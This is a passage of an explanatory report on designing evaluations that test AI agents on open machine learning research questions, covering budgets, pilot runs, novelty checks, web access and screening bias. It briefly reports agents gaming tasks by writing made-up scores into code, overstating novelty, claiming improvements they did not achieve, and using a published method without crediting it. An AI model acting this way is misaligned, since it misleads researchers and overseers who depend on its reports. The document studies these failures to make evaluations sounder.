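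Doubling the budget for a costly topic may therefore lead to a different experiment, while on a cheap topic much of the extra money may add little. The evidence is thin, though, with only one proposal for each of nine combinations. When the system ran again on the tool-use topic with the same academic budget, it proposed a different idea, so some of the differences may be due to chance. The robot trials also show why a budget has to list equipment as well as compute, since an agent with only a computer could not carry them out.

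### Pilot runs by people

A pilot run tests whether somebody can make progress in the time allowed, which an estimate cannot do. In the best-known human trials, Wijk, Lin and colleagues had 61 experts make 71 eight-hour attempts at the tasks in *RE-Bench*, an early METR benchmark of seven machine learning tasks with one to six H100s each. Of these attempts, 82% scored above zero, meaning they improved on the starting solution, and 24% matched or beat a strong reference solution.

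Together, these figures suggest that the tasks were neither impossible nor too easy. If nobody had scored above zero, the time limit or the instructions might have been the problem. But both percentages combine all seven tasks, so a designer would want to see the results for each task before accepting it.

The length of a pilot also affects its result. With two hours per task, the best agents of the time, which used o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts scored slightly higher. Those agents are long out of date, but people still need time to get started, so a two-hour human pilot could make a reasonable question look hopeless. Longer pilots need much more expert time, though. The 71 attempts took up to 568 hours, or about 81 hours per task, so most designers could pilot each question with only one or two people.

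### What can replace a reference solution

Wijk and colleagues used reference solutions to show that good scores were possible. For an open question, a designer can often show instead that an experiment within the budget would settle it, without knowing the answer. For the induction-head question, the designer could run a pilot that trains a few models of each size, measure the noise, and estimate how wide the final confidence interval would be. If the interval would be narrow enough to exclude 0.5 for most plausible results, the question fits the budget.

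Another test is to plant a known answer. Suppose the question is whether shifted data can be detected sooner from a tabular model's internals than from its outputs. The designer can corrupt a dataset so badly that any sensible detector should detect the change, then check that a simple one does. If it doesn't, the data or the measurements are inadequate, and an agent's failure to find a subtler signal would be uninformative.

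An unpublished answer, as in the shadow evaluation by Kirgis and colleagues, proves that somebody could answer the question, but not that the attempt budget is large enough. To show that, the original researchers would have to repeat the decisive experiment within the agent's limits, as Garikaparthi and colleagues did with published methods.

None of this works well for questions that ask for a new method, such as the X-ray measurement rule that Lee and colleagues' agents had to find. A successful pilot would show that such a rule exists, but a failed one would leave that uncertain. The designer can still compare how close agents come to the target, but their all failing would not prove that they lack research ability.

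A pilot that succeeds completely also answers the question. The question stays usable if the designer keeps that answer private, and graders can check the agents' results against it.

### Telling a bad fit from a failed attempt

When an agent does not answer a question, either the budget was too small or the agent used it badly. *DeltaML-Bench* shows how hard it can be to tell which afterwards. On at least six of its 48 tasks, no agent improved on the published result in any of 24 attempts. Three of the six use CIFAR, a pair of small-image datasets that researchers have competed on since 2009, so there may have been little left to gain. The agents, based on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, may also have been too weak. The setup test showed only that training would start, so it cannot distinguish between these explanations.

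A pilot can help if the designer changes one thing at a time:

| Change | What a clear improvement suggests |
|---|---|
| More compute or time | The budget was too small |
| A hint about a promising approach | The agent chose the wrong things to try |
| Working code for the main experiment | The agent had trouble with the programming |
| A person attempts it with the same budget | The question fits, and the agent fell short |

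Garikaparthi and colleagues made the first two changes after their GPT-5 agent beat the baseline in only one of 15 attempts. They resumed the best attempt at each task with another 12 hours and $10 of model usage, but the results did not improve. The agent spent much of the extra time on retries. The budget was probably not the main problem, since the team had already reproduced the original methods in the same setup.

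Garikaparthi and colleagues then told the agent the central idea of the withheld method. On a task about processing text from materials science, this raised its best score from 49% to 83% of the published method's, though the agent still did not beat the baseline. On a reinforcement learning task, the agent understood the idea of training on artificial experience from a generative model, but its program never produced any, and it scored 2% of the published result. They conclude that carrying out an idea was a bigger obstacle than finding one. That may not hold for today's much stronger agents, but the same tests would work on them.

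If extra budget doesn't change the result, that can be misleading, because an agent that wastes 12 hours may also waste 24. The logs are better evidence. If an agent stopped after using 20 of its 100 GPU-hours, or watched a frozen program until time ran out, the attempt is weak evidence about whether the budget was large enough. If it ran a sound experiment with every planned seed and the confidence interval still included the threshold, the budget was too small to give the definite answer the designer wanted.

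How a designer divides the pilot's time also matters. Moukpe and colleagues gave their best GPT-5 agent either four six-hour attempts or two 12-hour attempts at each task. Long attempts succeeded 49% of the time and short ones 34%, but the four short attempts solved 30 of the 48 tasks at least once, compared with 27 for the two long ones. The difference is small, but it suggests that several short attempts may be a good way to find out whether a question is answerable at all, provided the necessary experiment fits into one.

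Someone also has to check a pilot that appears to succeed, because an invented result would make a question that doesn't fit the budget look tractable. When Moukpe and colleagues audited the 12-hour attempts made with one combination of model and software, they flagged 48% for gaming the task, for instance by writing a made-up score into the code. If neither a person nor an agent makes genuine progress, the designer may not know why, but has no evidence that the question fits. Shrinking the question further or dropping it is then better than finding out during the full evaluation that it doesn't fit, when every agent will fail at it several times.

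## Checking that a question has not already been answered

A question that fits the budget is still useless as an open question if the agent can look up the answer. The designer may not have heard of an answer that already exists. Somebody may have published it, specialists may know it but not have published it, or it may follow immediately from published results even though nobody has drawn the conclusion.

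The induction-head question, whether a third attention layer at least halves the penalty for names split into different tokens, might already have been answered in one of three ways. A paper might report this exact comparison in an appendix without using the term "induction head". A researcher might have run the experiment, found the result dull and told only a few colleagues. Or a paper on another topic might list the accuracy of two- and three-layer models on both kinds of passage, from which a reader could quickly calculate the ratio.

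| Where the answer is | Check most likely to find it | Why the check can fail |
|---|---|---|
| In a publication | Literature search | The paper uses other terms or mentions the answer only in passing |
| With specialists, unpublished | The contributor's statement that the question is open, and a review by other specialists | They may not know about the work, and companies keep some results private |
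| In the consequences of published results | Specialist review, or a short trial in which a model tries to derive the answer from the literature | Nobody thinks of combining the right results |

A designer can also try to keep an existing answer from the agent by choosing questions whose answers appeared after the model's training cutoff, or by blocking the agent's access to the web. Neither precaution shows whether an answer exists. Choosing by date does not help if the answer follows from older results, because the model may have learned those, and blocking the web does not remove what the model learned in training.

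It is often debatable whether a machine learning question has been answered, because each experiment covers only certain models, data and settings. The designer has to decide whether a paper on similar models counts as an answer. One test is whether a reader could use the paper alone to choose between the outcomes defined for the question, such as "yes", "no" and "undecided". If the paper only makes one outcome seem more likely, the question can stay, but an agent that repeats the paper's conclusion without running the experiment should get no credit.

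### The Erdős problems in October 2025

Questions listed as open sometimes already have published answers. The best-known examples come from Thomas Bloom's website of Erdős problems, which listed 1,105 problems at the end of October 2025, 685 of them as open. The mathematicians Mehtaab Sawhney and Mark Sellke had GPT-5 look for existing solutions to the open ones, as they describe in a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025). In each prompt, they gave the model a link to the problem or a picture of its page and told it to search the internet for a solution despite the "open" label. GPT-5 found published solutions to ten problems, including one where only the second part was still listed as unsolved, and notable partial results on ten others.

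The claim changed as people repeated it. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, an early post said that GPT-5 had "solved" problem 339 by realising that somebody had solved it 20 years earlier. Sellke, who worked at OpenAI, then wrote that the model had identified ten problems "listed as open". Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, went further and said that it had found solutions to ten "previously unsolved" problems. Bloom objected, and Weil later deleted the post. In the Bloomberg column *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, Olson (2025) wrote that the model had simply scraped the answers off the internet.

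Some of the published answers to Erdős problems were very hard to find. Problem 339 comes from a 100-page paper that about 700 later works cite. The paper that settles problem 515 proves a more general theorem in different vocabulary, and mentions neither Erdős nor the problem. The solution to problem 1043 is a brief remark between two theorems, and most of the work behind it is in an earlier paper in German. For a partial result on problem 750, GPT-5 had to add an easy step to get from the published theorem to the statement Erdős asked about.

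Sawhney and Sellke explain that "open" on Bloom's website means roughly that at least one professional mathematician has searched the internet for a solution and found none. The label therefore depends on what Bloom, who keeps the list, knows. According to Quanta Magazine, 111 problems went from "open" to "solved" between the start of 2024 and August 2025, including some that people had solved years earlier. Problems in larger collections get even less checking. For *OpenFrontiers*, Yao, Wang and Zhang (2026) gathered 12,151 research problems, only 70 of them in machine learning. They marked 46% of the collection as "unassessed" and copied the "open" labels from their sources without verifying them.

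A second search of Bloom's list in December 2025 shows how much work the check can take. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) ran Google DeepMind's mathematics agent Aletheia on the 700 problems then listed as open. Human graders reached a definite verdict on 200 promising answers. They found 63 technically correct, but 50 of those answered a flawed or misread version of the problem. Of the other 13, eight already had published solutions. Aletheia had cited the existing solution for five of these and rediscovered it for three.

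The number of apparently new solutions fell from nine to five as Feng and colleagues, and then outside experts, searched the literature. The search took longer than checking the mathematics. An offhand remark in a 1981 paper answers one of the eight problems, though its authors seem not to have noticed. Another problem is a variant of a question from a 2012 selection test for the Chinese olympiad team. Of the remaining five solutions, one follows immediately from existing results. The team regards five as an upper limit and concludes that the problems had stayed open because they were obscure rather than difficult.

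The questions that agents answer may therefore be the ones most likely to have been answered already. A designer should repeat the literature search after an agent succeeds. The second search is also easier, because a specific method or number gives better search terms than an unanswered question.

### How well language models find earlier answers

Language models are useful for this search because they can start from the question itself, whereas a person has to guess the right keywords. Sawhney and Sellke found GPT-5's references generally accurate and never saw it invent one. In another account in the same collection, Timothy Gowers asked GPT-5 Pro for the source of a step in a proof, and it first cited a paper that did not exist, then a highly relevant one with the wrong authors. Someone therefore has to open and read whatever the model cites.

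It is harder to tell how many answers a model misses, but the eight published solutions in Feng and colleagues' results give a rough idea. All eight problems are numbered 1105 or lower, so they were probably on the list when GPT-5 searched it. If so, GPT-5 found at most 10 of 18 published solutions, or 56%, and others may still be undiscovered.

Yao and colleagues tested more recent models on 40 mathematics problems that people or AI systems had solved in 2026. The agents had three hours per problem and had to submit a formal proof that a computer could check. With access to the live web, GPT-6.1 Sol solved 27 problems, Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved 24, and the much smaller Qwen3.8-27B solved two. In nearly all of these successes, the agent had opened a page with a known solution. An agent that failed may also have found a solution but been unable to turn it into a valid formal proof, although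 34 of the 40 problems already had a public proof in the required format.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 solved six problems when it could decide when to stop, compared with 24 when the researchers kept resuming the session. A quick search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence that a question is open.

A designer should ask a model for earlier work as a separate task, because a model that offers its own solution may not mention an existing one. Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 a question about error-correcting codes that had interested them for years. After several false arguments, it produced an elegant proof of one half of the answer. They later learned that the mathematician Noga Alon had published the same proof nearly three years earlier. GPT-5 had not cited Alon's paper, but GPT-5 Pro did when somebody asked it in a new session whether it knew anything about the question.

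Agents are poor judges of the novelty of their own work. In InnovationEval, Owen and Bye found that the agents oversold their methods as new in both main write-ups and barely acknowledged existing work, even where their reasoning showed that they had relied on it. Separate AI reviewers may do better. An AI reviewer that assessed the paper on tabular models for Kirgis and colleagues wrote that the paper "largely confirms an existing prior", and the human expert also found that it mostly repeated published work. That is only one paper, and none of these projects measured how often a model is right when it reports that nobody has answered a question.

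Several imperfect searches are still better than one. A reasonable order would be:

1. Give a model with web access the full question and ask for a published answer, even if a list describes the question as open.
2. Repeat this in a new session, with the question reworded in the terms of a neighbouring field, and ask for partial answers as well.
3. Have a model try to answer the question from existing papers and their data, without running any experiments.
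4. Read the closest papers, including their appendices.
5. Ask two specialists who did not propose the question whether they know of an answer, published or not.

The third step is the most likely to reveal an answer that follows from published results. The first three steps cost little compared with the budget for an attempt, but a confidential question should not go to a service that may train on it.

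Bloom, Terence Tao and others now post reports of unsuccessful literature searches on the Erdős website. Sawhney and Sellke call such a report a "soft certificate" that the literature probably contains no solution. A designer can keep similar records that list the date, the model and the prompts, and explain why each of the closest papers doesn't answer the question. Anyone who reuses the question can then search only for newer work.

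### Shadow evaluations

A shadow evaluation uses unpublished answers, which are usually a problem. Kirgis and colleagues took their two questions from papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, and the original authors graded the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

One question was whether researchers can separate, measure and control a language model's "personas" (stable patterns in how it behaves) by changing its weights. The agent had to produce a method for causing chosen changes in behaviour, evidence on whether it could combine those changes, and a test on a behaviour it had not trained for. In the other question, the detector for tabular models had to ignore harmless changes in the data, such as rescaling. The agent could inspect the model's internals but had no correct labels for the new data.

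Despite the rule against hints, the tabular question listed four properties that set these models apart and included the remark that a detector that did not use them would leave "signal on the table". The agent also had to explain why its approach would not work as well on other types of model. These hints showed the agent where to look and implied that there was something to find.

Both main attempts used Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenClaw, open-source software that lets a model use tools over several days. Each agent had $3,000 of model usage, GPU credits and access to the open web. The team extended the original five-day limit to six days because the agents still recommended rejecting the drafts in their own reviews and had listed further experiments to try. The team also fixed a software fault and asked for clearer rewrites.

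The original authors rejected both papers:

| Criterion | Personas | Tabular detector |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Clarity | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Significance | 2 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Originality | 3 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| Overall | 2 of 6, reject | 1 of 6, strong reject |

David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, who reviewed the personas paper, found the choice of experiments "bizarre" and thought the agent had picked the personality traits by hand. The tabular agent did offer its own detector, which used only the model's predictions and beat two published methods on artificially shifted data. But its score fell from 0.76 on artificial shifts to 0.60 on real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

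Kirgis and colleagues repeated the tabular question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, Codex. This agent used up its $3,000 in just over two days and also failed to make a new contribution, although it found a real dataset with a natural shift. The failure was therefore probably not specific to one model or its software.

The co-authors admit several limitations besides the graders' possible bias towards their own approach. There were only five attempts, including two pilots, and the two papers may not represent other kinds of research, such as incremental questions that need less creativity. The agents knew that graders would use a NeurIPS form. They also had to submit a paper and could not report that they had no worthwhile result. This may have encouraged the tabular agent to turn a few failed ideas into a general negative claim. The co-authors disagree about whether the agents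 lacked creativity, lacked judgment or became stuck on their first ideas.

The core team is also known to think that runaway self-improvement is unlikely to come soon, and it acknowledges that this view could have affected the design and interpretation of the study. In the essay *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan say they would like future teams to include "adversarial collaborators" who disagree with them.

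The method is a stronger check on novelty than most alternatives. The two papers cited 52 and 69 works, and their authors had spent months on the questions, so they had probably searched the literature more thoroughly than a designer could for each candidate. They can vouch only for their own answer, though, since another group may be about to publish the same one. Before using a question, a designer should also ask whether the authors have presented the work in a talk or put the code online.

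### InnovationEval

Owen and Bye instead used a published answer, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), from a January 2026 paper. In this technique, a model improves by learning from its own earlier mistakes. The models they first tested had not seen the paper in training, and the evaluation gave them no internet access. The question was therefore new to the agents, but because an answer was already public, it tested rediscovery and was not strictly an open question.

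Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a new post-training method that would beat a strong baseline. The agents had to think of ideas, implement them, interpret the results and decide when to stop. The score measured how close they came to the human researchers' improvement.

Only GPT-5.6 Sol improved on the baseline. On a generous assessment, it achieved 35% of SDPO's gains, but its method made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and counted only the part of the method that followed the task's rules, the figure was 15%. Even this small gain seems to have come from copying methods the model already had access to. Fable 5's technique did not improve performance, contrary to the claim in its write-up.

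By the time Owen and Bye finished their report in October, newer models had come out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra scored highest of any model, using a method derived from a partial copy of SDPO. It never named SDPO as its source, but it had searched the starting code for "SDPO". Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and stopped after several negative experiments. In a separate experiment, Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result.

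The question could still test whether a model can make a known technique work, which evidently remained difficult, but it could no longer test whether a new model could think of the technique. A designer can plan for this from the start by giving agents the paper in some attempts and not in others. If an agent fails even with the paper, its failure without the paper is weak evidence about whether it can think of the idea.

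### How questions expire

A question can expire for one model before it does for another. Yao and colleagues count a solved problem as usable only if the solution appeared after the model's training cutoff and no AI system from the same developer contributed the key mathematics. They apply the second rule because developers may train later models on what earlier ones produced. Here is how many of their 40 problems remained usable for five of the models:

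| Model | Training cutoff, or release date if unpublished | Usable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | June 2026 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | June 2026 | 30 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | June 2026 | 15 |
| GLM-5.3 | August 2026 | 16 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September 2026 | 5 |

GPT-6.1 Sol has few usable problems because OpenAI's models contributed the key mathematics to 21 of the 40. Open questions generally get solved more slowly than the table suggests, since Yao and colleagues chose problems that had recently been solved. But the table still shows why a single date for the whole set is not enough.

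Shadow evaluations also go out of date quickly. The personas paper was already public when Kirgis and colleagues reported their results in August 2026, so a new agent with web access could now find the original answer. Publishing an evaluation can also make its questions easier. Kirgis and colleagues released the expert reviews, and a future model could learn from them which mistakes the graders disliked. Epoch AI generally avoids linking directly to solutions of its Erdős problems for a similar reason.

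Keeping questions private slows the rate at which they get answered, but other researchers can still answer them. Each attempt with a commercial model also sends the question to the company that runs the model, so the designer needs an assurance that the company will not train on the attempts. Once a private question is no longer in use, the designer can publish it with its search records and the agents' results so that outsiders can check it.

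Replacing expired questions keeps the evaluation going but makes results harder to compare over time. If last year's agents answered two of ten questions and this year's answer five of ten different ones, the new questions may be easier. Having an older model attempt the new questions, if its developer still offers it, helps show whether the agents improved or the questions got easier. This increases the budget needed, as does finding new authors for every round of shadow evaluations. Kirgis and colleagues plan to use a larger set of papers next.

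Designers should also retest the questions they keep. Before each round, they can search for newly published answers and ask every new model, without web access, to describe any known answer. If a model describes the answer, its results on that question should not count as discovery. A model that doesn't describe the answer may still have learned it in training, so designers also need to read the logs for signs of this, such as Astra's search for "SDPO".

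### Blocking or allowing the web

With the web blocked, Yao and colleagues' agents solved between none and seven of the 40 problems. They solved more with the live web, mostly because they found existing solutions there. For example, agents failed to solve one Erdős problem in 28 attempts without the live web, but solved it in 11 of 14 attempts with it. In all 11, the agent had opened the problem's page or its discussion thread, which links to a proof.

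However, an agent without web access cannot download data, look up error messages or read recent papers to check whether an idea is new, as researchers do. It may spend its budget reinventing a method from last month, or fail because it lacks a software package. Designers who block the web should at least supply the papers, data and software that a researcher would start with.

Letting agents search a frozen copy of the web is a compromise between full web access and none. Yao and colleagues let agents search four sources, including Wikipedia and a repository of research papers, but only for content that was public before 6 January 2026, a week before the first solution appeared. Their system checked the historical version of each result, because an old page may now link to the answer. Search access made little difference to the number of problems solved. It might matter more in machine learning,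 where agents often need recent methods and documentation.

The task's own files can also contain the answer. At least 35 of the original problem files in Yao and colleagues' collection recorded a solution, so the researchers kept these files away from the agents. They also rewrote comments in 47 files because the comments hinted at the answer, and they removed lines that showed whether a problem was solved. For a machine learning question, the equivalent is to search the starting code for the method's name, leftover settings and results.

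Whether to give the agent web access depends on where the answer is. If the answer exists only in an unpublished paper, the agent can use the open web, as in the shadow evaluations, where both original authors were impressed by the literature reviews this allowed. If the answer is public but newer than the model's training data, the web has to be blocked or frozen. Garikaparthi and colleagues reduce the risk of memorisation by using 2025 papers, but a recent date does not stop an agent from finding a paper online.

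If nobody seems to have answered the question, the designer can let agents use the web and record every page they open. This is closer to real research, and Lee and colleagues also gave their agents open web access. If an agent then finds a published answer, the novelty check failed, so the designer should remove the question for every agent and not count the result as a discovery.

Logs can also support a claim that an agent did not look up an answer. Sébastien Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro the first version of a mathematics paper and asked it to improve the main theorem. A later version with the best possible result was already online. The model improved the theorem but did not reach that result. Bubeck found no web search in its reasoning records, and its proof was quite different from the published one.

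## Removing questions with easy answers

A literature search may show that nobody has answered a question, but it can't show that answering it takes any skill.

### Five kinds of trivial question

| Why it is trivial | Example | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| One obvious run settles it | Does rounding a model's parameters to four bits lower its score on a new benchmark? | Ask which items the model starts to get wrong, and require the explanation to predict its errors on a second benchmark |
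| Routine tuning is enough | Can an agent cut a small image classifier's error by a tenth? | Give the baseline 50 tuning runs first, and allow any new method the same number |
| An informed guess is almost surely right | Does a language model predict new text better after training on twice as much text? | Ask how often a model can reread the same text before another pass makes its predictions worse |
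| The answer follows from the definitions | Do models with lower perplexity on a text give that text a higher probability? | Ask whether lower perplexity on a text goes with better answers to questions about it |
| A weak null result passes as an answer | Can a simple classifier tell from a model's internals that the model is about to make a mistake? | Accept "no" only from an experiment that would probably have detected a classifier with 60% accuracy |

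Some questions need no experiment because the definitions of their terms already answer them. One example is whether a model's perplexity on a text, a measure of how badly it predicts the text, falls when the model gives that text a higher probability. It must, because perplexity is calculated from that probability. Most questions of this kind are harder to spot. A designer might define "hard" items as those that most models fail, and then ask whether models do worse on hard items. Writing down how to calculate each quantity usually reveals that the answer is built into the definitions.

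Guessing is difficult to rule out. Stump, Calvo Cortes and colleagues (2026) collected 100 research-level mathematics questions with known answers for *Benchmarks in Leipzig*, and told contributors that a reader with several guesses should have no realistic chance of being right. This was sometimes hard to achieve because several questions had only a few possible answers. A machine learning question whose outcomes are "yes", "no" and "undecided" always has this weakness, so the designer has to ask for a number or give credit only for the evidence.

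Underpowered null results matter because agents presented them as findings in the shadow evaluations by Kirgis and colleagues. Suppose an agent tests the classifier in the last row on 40 examples, half of them mistakes. If the classifier's true accuracy is 60%, the test will distinguish it from guessing only about one time in five. With 400 examples, it will do so about 98% of the time. A rule that sets the smallest effect the experiment must be able to detect therefore excludes a null result from 40 examples and accepts one from 400.

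### Asking for the answer in advance

A designer can't always tell from reading a question whether its answer is predictable. Before anyone runs an experiment, the designer can ask a few specialists and language models to give a probability for each possible outcome, without seeing one another's answers. The designer then drops the question if, for example, all of them give the same outcome a probability of at least 90%.

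This works only if the forecasters know when they can predict a result. Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asked researchers which of two competing ideas from conference papers had won on more of the benchmarks. A pair might be two ways of getting around a chatbot's safety training, for example. Five experts judged each of 45 pairs about language models, spending about nine minutes per pair. Their majority vote was right 48.9% of the time, no better than chance. The best expert on each topic, chosen with hindsight, reached only 60%. Leading models of the time did no better than chance on the full set of 1,585 pairs. After training on 6,000 earlier pairs, and with a tool for searching papers, GPT-4.1 was right on 64.4% of the experts' pairs and 77% of the full set.

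More recent models can predict some results without special training. *Can We Predict Before Executing Machine Learning Agents?* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could pick the better of two programs for the same machine learning task, given a description of the data. DeepSeek-V3.2 picked the better program in 61.5% of 18,438 pairs, and was right more often when it was more confident.

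In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) also asked models to predict the size of the effect. They had three models propose and carry out changes to working programs for eight old competition tasks, which gave 269 usable results. Five models then predicted the new score from the old program, its score and the proposed change. The best, Claude Opus 5.5, predicted the right direction for 82% of the changes and accounted for about half of the variation in the size of their effects. The directions were probably easier to predict than in ordinary research, because the proposing models were told to make the score worse in half of the cases.

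Bansal and colleagues also found that all five models underestimated large changes. When a change improved the score by two standard deviations, Opus 5.5 predicted about 1.2. A designer who drops questions because models predict small effects may therefore lose some with large ones. Accuracy also varied greatly by subject. Opus 5.5's predictions accounted for 94% of the variation when the task was classifying toxic comments, but only 39% when it was identifying dog breeds. It makes sense to test forecasters on a few recent results from the same subject before relying on them.

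The most encouraging evidence for the method comes from the natural sciences. In *SciPredict* (2026), experts predicted the outcomes of experiments and rated how feasible each prediction was. They were right about 20% of the time overall, but about 80% of the time on the questions they rated most feasible and 5% on those they rated least feasible. The models' overall accuracy was similar, between 14% and 26%, but their confidence was a much poorer guide to whether they were right. If this also holds in machine learning, an expert's confidence is a better reason to drop a question than a model's.

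Wide disagreement among experts does not make a question good, either. Many of the changes that Bansal and colleagues measured had effects so small that their direction may have depended on how the data happened to be split. Experts might be evenly divided on such a question because the effect is close to zero. The designer can avoid this by stating how large a difference must be to count.

### When the experts agree and are wrong

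A confident consensus may be mistaken, in which case the screen removes some of the most valuable questions. In Wen and colleagues' results, the majority of experts was wrong on half of the pairs, but a rule that requires confident agreement would probably have kept most of these pairs because the experts mostly disagreed. Individual experts agreed with the majority 75.1% of the time, compared with about 69% for five people tossing coins.

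In 2020, one team published a conclusion about how to balance model size and training data, which another team overturned in 2022. Forecasters screening questions in 2021 might well have agreed on the wrong answer to this one. Experts can also share a bias. Wen and colleagues selected pairs of ideas in which the more mathematically complex one had lost, and found that the complexity often misled the experts.

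To avoid discarding questions with a confident but untested consensus, a designer can ask each forecaster what their confidence rests on. If somebody has run nearly the same experiment, the designer can drop the question. If everyone is extrapolating from smaller models or repeating a common assumption, the answer is untested, and the question may be worth a pilot run. The designer could also reserve two places in a set of 20 for questions of this kind. Graders should then give no credit for repeating the consensus without evidence. It is better to include only a few such questions, because they may be too easy if the consensus turns out to be right.

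### Letting agents try first

The designer can also check people's predictions by attempting the question. The simplest attempt is to run a standard method with default settings or a random search over settings, which identifies questions that need only routine tuning. Jaffe and Sherburn require each task to have a deliberately weak baseline that a human expert can far exceed within the compute budget. The best achievable score must also be far better than the expert's.

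The next step is to have a current agent attempt the question and drop the question if the agent succeeds. Nie and colleagues used an inexpensive version of this for their unsolved questions from Stack Exchange. GPT-4o wrote an answer, and a second model estimated the chance that it was correct and the chance that an expert could solve the question. They dropped a question if the first estimate averaged above 40% or the second above 70%. Human reviewers then saw answers from three other models and removed the remaining near-trivial questions. Asking only for a written answer is a weaker test for a machine learning question, because the agent may need to run experiments to find out anything.

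*Benchmarks in Leipzig* shows how misleading a single attempt can be. Its 49 contributors wrote most of the questions at a three-day workshop in May 2026. Five models tried each question when its author submitted it, and the organisers accepted it only if at most three of them got it right. Stump and colleagues then arranged further rounds:

| Date in 2026 | Models | Attempts by each model | Questions the best model solved | Questions no model had yet solved |
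|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 May | Five models and their predecessors | 1 | 44 | 41 |
| 22 May | Three of the five | 20 | 75 | 16 |
| 2 June | Two versions with more thinking time | 3 | 88 | 2 |
| 28 September | Seven newer models, two of them in two versions | 1 | 91 | 1 |

A designer who stopped after the first round would have believed 41 questions were beyond current models. Within three weeks, models of the same generation had solved all but two of them. The rounds also differ in whether models could search the web and run code, so the number of attempts does not explain the whole drop. The second round alone gives a cleaner comparison. An average attempt by GPT-5.5 solved 52 of the 100 questions, but its 20 attempts together solved 75. For Claude Opus 4.7, the figures were 15 and 44.

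Opus 4.7 solved each of 19 questions in no more than three of its 20 attempts. If an agent has a 15% chance of solving a question, a single attempt will fail 85% of the time, five attempts will all fail 44% of the time, and 20 attempts will all fail 4% of the time. Using a stronger model does not fully make up for having fewer attempts. There were four questions that no model solved in September, but weaker models had solved two of them in May, when they had 20 attempts each.

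The agents that screen the questions should have at least the same tools and settings as those in the evaluation. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 68 questions with web search alone and 90 when it could also run code and had a higher effort setting.

A designer can treat an open question as easy if several independent attempts reach the same conclusion with evidence that meets the success conditions. When the answer is known, checking 20 attempts against it easily shows if one was right. For an open question, someone would have to judge all 20 to find that out, and if the attempts reach 20 different conclusions, the question isn't easy.

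Repeated attempts at machine learning questions are also far more expensive. At the illustrative prices used earlier, an attempt with 100 H100-hours costs $600 before grading, so 20 attempts would cost $12,000 per question. It is cheaper to start with one short attempt by each of several agents, drop the questions they solve, and repeat attempts only on the rest.

### Bias against the agents used for screening

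Screening with an agent makes the remaining questions unfairly hard for that agent. Suppose agents A and B each solve 20 of 40 questions. Both solve the same ten, each solves another ten that the other misses, and neither solves the last ten. If the designer removes the questions A solved, 20 remain. B solved ten of these and A solved none, although they did equally well on the full set. On a new attempt, A will probably solve a few of the questions it missed by bad luck, but it will still be at a disadvantage.

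Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, used each of 18 language models in turn to remove the easy questions from four datasets, then ranked all 18 on the remaining questions. Except for the weakest models, which had little room to fall, a model typically dropped several places when it had done the filtering itself, and none rose. The order of the models that hadn't done the filtering also changed with the choice of filter. These models are out of date, but the bias comes from the selection rule and would affect newer ones too.

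The bias can extend to related models and last for years. The designers of TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, removed questions that a version of GPT-3 answered correctly. *Benchmark Inflation* (2024) reports that other GPT-3 models did significantly better on the part of the test that was not filtered this way. The version of GPT-3 used for filtering is no longer available, so nobody can repeat the procedure. For this reason, designers should keep the filtering agents' attempts.

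Using several agents reduces the problem but does not remove it. Suppose three agents vote and the designer keeps a question if at most one of them solves it. Agent A's vote matters only when exactly one of the other two solves the question, which then stays if A fails and is removed if A succeeds. In *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, Li (2026) proved that when an agent's vote and score come from the same answers, such rules never give it a higher score on the remaining questions than it would get if an outsider had voted in its place. On the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, voting models were still at a disadvantage when they answered the questions in a different prompt format. When one family of models held half of the votes, its non-voting members were also at a modest disadvantage.

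Designers should therefore choose the filtering agents from several developers. If possible, they should leave these agents out of the final comparison, or at least mark their scores and use new attempts. If the same agents must be used for both filtering and the final comparison, the designer can limit the removal to questions that all of them solve. In the example with A and B, this removes ten questions, and each agent keeps ten correct answers out of the remaining 30. Both agents lose the same number of correct answers, so their order cannot change, though they may still look worse than an agent that took no part in the filtering.

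### Broken questions that look hard

No agent can solve an impossible question, so removing the questions that agents solve leaves every impossible one in the set. If five of 100 candidates are impossible and agents solve 80 of the other 95, the share of impossible questions rises from 5% to 25% of the 20 that remain.

Three experts reviewed each of the 500 programming tasks in SWE-bench Verified before the benchmark's release. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reports a later audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. The most common flaw was a test that accepted only one way of writing the program. One test required a function name that the task description never mentioned. OpenAI then used models'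 attempts and records of their failures to look for flaws in a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro. According to The Decoder, roughly 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken.

Hard exam questions have similar problems. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult multi-subject test, had reference answers that were wrong or physically impossible. Stump and colleagues cite a review of FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, that found errors in 42% of its problems. They also had to remove three of their own questions and later corrected four answers, changing three of them to match GPT-5.5 Pro's.

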